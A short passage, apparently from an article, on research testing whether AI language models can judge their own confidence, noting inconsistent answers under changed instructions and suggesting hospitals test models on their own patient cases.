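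Some models succeeded at Ackerman's games, which required them to use their confidence in an unusual way, but few succeeded on all four sets of questions. When models chose to answer a question, their answer also differed from the one they gave in the first test nearly 30 percent of the time, although only the surrounding instructions had changed. Steyvers and Peters write that people's ability to judge their own performance may depend partly on the subject, and that researchers need to examine whether the same is true of models. A hospital should therefore test a model's confidence on its own patients, including rare cases, instead of assuming that good results on general knowledge will carry over.
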